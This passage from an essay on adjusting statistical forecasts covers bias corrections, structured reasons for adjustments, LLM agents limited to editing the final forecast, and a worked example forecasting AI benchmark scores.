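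Blanc reviews mixed results for the correction. It cut the squared error of one expert's 33 macroeconomic forecasts by nearly 25%, and it significantly improved 6,302 forecasts of company earnings. In Goodwin's study of three companies, it improved the forecasts at two, though significantly at only one. But when Bohara and others applied it in 1987 to the combined forecasts of 50 to 60 economists, the forecasts became less accurate for all four variables. Blanc notes that combined forecasts tend to have little bias to remove, and that all four variables had clear trends. Both are likely to be true of a crowd's median forecasts for a rising benchmark.

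Trends interfere with the regression because forecasts and outcomes rise together, so it shows a close match and little bias even if the forecasts contain no information beyond the trend. In Blanc's cash-flow data, the correction typically cut squared error by 24% on series without a trend or seasonal pattern, more than any other method. On series with a trend, the correction did not help, while averaging the expert's forecast with a statistical one cut squared error by 16%.

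A related method worked well for Fildes and colleagues, who had thousands of forecasts to learn from. They estimated weights for the baseline and the adjustment from the older data, then applied them to the newer data. For forecasts that planners had raised, this cut the mean error from 42.5% to 32.9% at the manufacturers and from 47.7% to 27.4% at the retailer. They warn that automatic corrections may discourage planners or lead them to distort their forecasts to cancel the correction.

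Correcting forecasts for past errors can make them worse when there is little data, as the 2021 and 2022 benchmark contests show. Hypermind's first forecasts were too low by 1.94 on the log-odds scale for MATH and by 0.44 for MMLU. Adding those errors to its next forecasts would have raised MMLU from 72.5% to 80%, much closer to the outcome of 86.4%, but it would have raised MATH from 64.1% to 93%, far above the outcome of 69.6%.

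### Asking for a reason and sizing each event

Another approach is to keep the baseline unless someone asks to change it and gives a reason. Petropoulos and colleagues cite Goodwin's 2000 study as evidence that people make fewer unnecessary changes when they have to document their reasons. They also report that explaining how the statistical forecast works improved people's adjustments when the series had a simple pattern.

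Filtering out bad adjustments could make forecasts much more accurate. When Fildes and colleagues cancelled a random half of the adjustments that had gone in the wrong direction, the mean error on the forecasts that manufacturers had raised fell from 42.5% to 35.0%. Nobody can identify those adjustments in advance, so asking forecasters for their reasons might not reduce error by as much.

They suggest that planners choose their reasons from a standard list, which would make it easier to look up similar past events and to estimate each event's effect separately instead of choosing one overall number. None of the four companies did this, so planners could easily count the same news twice or leave something out.

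The evidence for estimating parts separately is encouraging but indirect. Feddersen and Cleophas describe an earlier study in which people who forecast a series in parts did significantly better than people who used unstructured judgment. But splitting a series into parts is a different task from estimating the separate effects of a promotion and a price change.

All these methods depend on keeping both the baseline and the final forecast, and nobody can calculate *k* without both. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, argue for monitoring the accuracy of adjustments because people may use their information badly. Fildes and Goodwin also recommend investigating large errors afterwards to improve the process rather than assign blame.

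### Language-model agents that may only make certain changes

In 2026, two research groups gave the planner's job to a language model. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues built a system that keeps past values, the baseline and the final forecast in separate columns of a table. The agent can edit only the final forecast. It can add to, multiply or cap the values over a range of dates, or replace the values for particular days. Its instructions require it to give evidence and a confidence level for every change, and to make no change if the baseline already reflects an event.

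Liao and colleagues at the travel company Trip.com tested the system on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. The baseline came from TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model that saw only past sales. Over 23 days around the 2026 Spring Festival, the agent cut the average error from 530 to 119 in the paper's rescaled units. It had looked up the previous year's festival and copied the shape of that year's sales slump.

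In a 126-day test with four holidays, the agent's changes cut the average miss from 260 to 186. The gain came from the 20 holiday days. On ordinary days, the average miss was about 204 before the changes and 205 after them. The agent therefore largely avoided the mistake of De Baets and Harvey's students, who changed good forecasts for normal periods.

However, the baseline was easy to improve because it had no holiday calendar. Prophet, a standard statistical method that had one, missed by 183 over the same 126 days, about the same as the agent. The test was also very small, covering one route and a handful of holidays. In a separate trial, letting the agent consult notes on its past errors made one week's forecast slightly worse and the next week's much better.

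*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) reports a broader test on seven datasets covering electricity prices, electricity demand and shop sales. A language model first labels the expected effect of each outside factor, such as the weather or a promotion, on a five-step scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. It then chooses the size of the adjustment. Once the outcome is known, the model tries four other sets of labels and stores the best set as an example for next time, but only if the resulting adjustment improves on the baseline.

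The adjustments cut squared error by 6% to 29%, depending on the dataset. Much of this improvement relied on the stored examples. Without them, the adjusted forecasts of electricity demand had squared errors 8% to 16% higher than the baseline's.

Labelling each factor first helped only slightly. On the five electricity-price datasets, it lowered squared error by 3.4% when the model had no stored examples, but it raised the average absolute error on three of the five. Kwon and colleagues also found that a forecasting model given the outside data directly could do much better than the agent. On German electricity prices, its squared error was less than half the agent's, though this advantage disappeared when the researchers shifted one input by 12 hours. Extra information that comes as reliable numbers with a long history probably belongs in the baseline.

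### A benchmark forecast from start to finish

Suppose a benchmark requires exact answers, so guessing scores nothing. Its record was 5% two years ago and rose at six-month intervals to 7%, 10%, 20% and, today, 34%. The task is to forecast the record a year from now. The scores are invented, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

The forecaster starts with the ceiling. A check of some of the questions suggests that 8% have faulty answers, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for SWE-bench Verified. That puts the ceiling at about 92%, and each score *x* becomes

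y = ln(x / (92 − x)).

Today's 34% becomes −0.53. The forecaster fits one line to all five scores and another to the last three, then extends each slope from today's score.

| Scores used | Rise in *y* per year | Forecast, ceiling 92% | Forecast, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.17 | 60% | 62% |
| Last three | 1.57 | 68% | 70% |
| Midway between the two slopes | 1.37 | 64% | 66% |

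The forecaster has no strong reason to prefer either window, so they take the middle row. The baseline is *y* = −0.53 + 1.37 = 0.84, which converts back to 64%. Settling the window at this stage makes sense because OTexts advises against using adjustments to correct a pattern the statistical method seems to have missed.

The next step is to account for news that the scores don't reflect. It helps to measure each item in months of normal progress, where one month is a rise of 0.114 in *y*.

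A company has announced a model for next month and says it scores 50%, which is 6.2 months of progress over today's record. But a gap like the one between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's figures for o3 on FrontierMath would lower that 50% to about 43%. The baseline already accounts for new models and predicts a record of about 36% by next month. The announcement therefore adds only the difference between 36% and 43%, or 2.4 months of progress.

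A new training method might add six months of progress beyond what new methods usually bring. The forecaster gives this a one-in-four chance, so the expected gain is 1.5 months.

Finally, the leading company may not report its score, in which case the record would go to a competitor. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues put the ten best models, from several companies, within about 0.2 units of each other on their capability scale. The leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year on that scale, so 0.2 units is about 4.4 months of progress. If the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the company won't report its score, the adjustment is −1.7 months.

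| News | At face value | After allowing for the baseline and the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Announced model | +6.2 months | +2.4 months |
| New training method | +6.0 months | +1.5 months |
| Leading company may not report | −4.4 months | −1.7 months |
| Total | +7.8 months | +2.2 months |
| Resulting forecast | 78% | 69% |

Taking the news at face value would raise the forecast by 14 points, mostly by double counting or treating a possibility as a certainty. The more careful estimate raises it by 5. Even if the leading company were certain to stay silent, the baseline would fall only to 54%. Some respondents forecast low scores on Cybench because companies might hide their results, but that would justify a very low number only if several companies stayed silent for much longer.

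The forecaster has no record from which to estimate *k*, so they finish by averaging the adjusted forecast with the baseline, which gives 67%. They save all three numbers (64%, 69% and 67%), the size of each change and the reason for it.

Choosing between the two windows moves this forecast by 8 points, while all the news together moves it by 5 and the final averaging by 2. An hour spent checking the scores and their dates would probably improve the forecast more than an hour on the news. The range around 67% should be far wider than the gap between the two windows' forecasts, because one of the reconstructed trends for OSWorld missed by 25 points in under a year.

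### Whether averaging would have helped AI Digest's respondents

AI Digest's respondents did not see a fitted trend line, so averaging their median forecast with a trend is closer to Blattberg and Hoch's method than to halving an adjustment. This table shows that average for the three benchmarks with a usable trend. The faster trend is measured between the two record scores, and the slower one also includes the time from the second record to the survey's close.

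| Benchmark and trend | Trend | Median forecast | Average | Outcome | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, faster | 68% | 60% | 64% | 72.6% | Trend |
| OSWorld, slower | 48% | 60% | 54% | 72.6% | Median |
| Cybench, faster | 97% | 62% | 80% | 82% | Average |
| Cybench, slower | 80% | 62% | 71% | 82% | Trend |
| RE-Bench, faster | 1.48 | 1.1 | 1.29 | 1.13 | Median |
| RE-Bench, slower | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.13 | Median |

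The average improved on the median forecast in three of the six rows and was the best of the three numbers only once, on Cybench, where the faster trend was too high and the respondents' forecast was too low. On OSWorld both were too low, so their errors could not cancel.

Across OSWorld and Cybench, the respondents missed by 16 points on average. Averaging their forecasts with the faster trends would have cut that to 6 points, and averaging them with the slower trends would have cut it to 15. For Cybench, averaging the respondents' median with the faster trend gives 80%, or 88% if the average is taken on the log-odds scale.

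For the other two benchmarks, averaging would have made the forecasts less accurate. The trend for SWE-bench Verified was 98%, and even capped at 92% it would have moved the respondents' median of 88% further from the outcome of 80.9%. On FrontierMath, the trend was about 2% before o3 and almost 100% after it, and both were further from the outcome than the respondents' forecasts. Equal averaging would have clearly helped on one of the five benchmarks, and on OSWorld only with the right window.

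Halving the adjustment would have done no better in the few AI cases with something like a baseline. If Steinhardt had lowered his 2023 MATH forecast by only half as much, it would have been 9.5 points too high instead of 3.4. For the FrontierMath respondents who answered after o3, *k* was 0.75, the break-even point, so halving their increase would have turned a forecast 10 points too high into one 10 points too low.

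### Where benchmarks differ from product sales

Blanc calculated that Theil's correction usually needs 10 to 20 past forecasts to be worth using, and more if the bias is small. The manufacturers in the four-company study produced more than 10,000 forecasts in about two years, but someone who forecasts five benchmarks once a year has only five after the first year.

Those five forecasts also count for less than five, because one strong model can raise every score at once. If the errors on *n* benchmarks have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as reliable as that of

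n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks are worth 1.7 independent forecasts and twenty are worth 1.9. Adding benchmarks hardly helps, so the forecaster has to wait for more years to pass. At 1.7 a year, it takes about six years to collect the equivalent of ten.

A bias measured over six years may not last into the seventh. Blanc found that if a forecaster's bias changes after it is measured, correcting for the old bias can make the forecast less accurate. Planners face this problem too, but benchmark scores can go from almost nothing to their maximum within two or three years, which a product's sales seldom do. Forecasters then move on to a new benchmark with no history.

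When a benchmark has few scores of its own, forecasters can draw on results from other benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suggest forecasting such a benchmark from their general capability trend, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. A forecaster would still need a few scores to estimate how strongly the new benchmark responds to a rise in general capability, and the trend itself can change pace, as it did in April 2024.
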